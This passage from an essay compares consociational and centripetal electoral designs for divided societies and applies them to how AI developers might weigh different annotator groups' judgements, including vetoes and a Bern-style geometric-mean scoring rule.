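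Horowitz also describes how winning more seats can reduce a group's influence. When US officials draw districts in which a minority has most of the voters, the minority wins more seats, but the neighbouring districts then contain fewer minority voters, and their representatives have less reason to care about those voters. Personalisation could have a similar effect. If D's judgements shape only the answers that D's members receive, they no longer affect the answers everyone else receives, including answers about D.

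### Do proportional systems calm divisions or entrench them?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether proportional representation helps countries with deep ethnic or religious divisions. Lijphart (2004), in *Constitutional Design for Divided Societies*, recommends combining it with a power-sharing cabinet. Consociationalism, the approach he founded, also includes self-government for the groups and vetoes over matters vital to them. Its supporters expect groups to have less reason to turn to violence if they cannot be permanently excluded from power.

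Horowitz objects that an electoral system helps shape the divisions it reflects. If a party can win its share of seats with the votes of one ethnic group, it has little reason to appeal to anyone else, and factions that might have stayed together can split without losing much. He prefers rules that make politicians seek votes outside their own group before the election. One example is the alternative vote, in which voters rank the candidates and a winner usually needs second choices from other groups. This approach is called centripetalism because it rewards movement towards the centre.

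Neither approach has a strong record. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, counted 78 countries that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. About 20 adopted some form of power sharing in central government. Nine of these arrangements lasted, and four to six worked reasonably well. He argues that vetoes tend to produce deadlock, which majorities resent but cannot easily escape. His own approach can weaken over time. In Malaysia, Malay and Chinese parties formed an alliance in the 1950s because the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes. Later changes to the constituencies gave Malay voters more weight, and the Chinese parties lost much of their influence.

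Many countries mix the two approaches, so we can't tell from their histories which works better. Bogaards, in *Consociationalism and Centripetalism*, classes Malaysia as both, and says Burundi uses proportional representation but requires parties to nominate candidates from several ethnic groups. He thinks including every group need not conflict with encouraging moderation. Reilly and Reynolds (2000), in *Electoral Systems and Conflict in Divided Societies*, find no system that suits all divided societies. Kaminski concludes that proportional representation works best when other institutions help leaders cooperate and groups are organised but not completely polarised.

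The dispute applies only partly to AI. Horowitz's argument relies on politicians moderating their positions to win votes, and annotators have no such motive. His objection that institutions shape preferences is more relevant, because people may adopt views they see repeatedly in a model's answers. A model that gave each group its own kind of answer might entrench the groups' differences, while one that always gave compromise answers might make everyone's opinions more alike.

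Training could also use vetoes, with each group able to block any answer it found harmful. If four groups each objected to 10 percent of answers, independently of the others, together they would block about 34 percent.

A Swiss electoral rule suggests a less drastic way to favour answers that appeal across groups. Bogaards describes how the canton of Bern fills the government seat it reserves for a politician from the French-speaking Bernese Jura. The rule multiplies each candidate's share of the vote in the Jura by their share in the whole canton and takes the square root. A candidate therefore needs support from both the minority and the majority.

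A developer could score answers in the same way. If 90 percent of all annotators approve of an answer but only 10 percent of D's members do, its score is 0.3, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. An answer with 60 percent approval from both scores 0.6 and wins. Approval percentages have a fixed zero, so this method avoids a problem with rewards, where adding a constant can change which answer wins. But it would give D, with 7 percent of the population, as much influence as the whole population, and an attacker would need only a few false accounts in D to make almost any answer lose.
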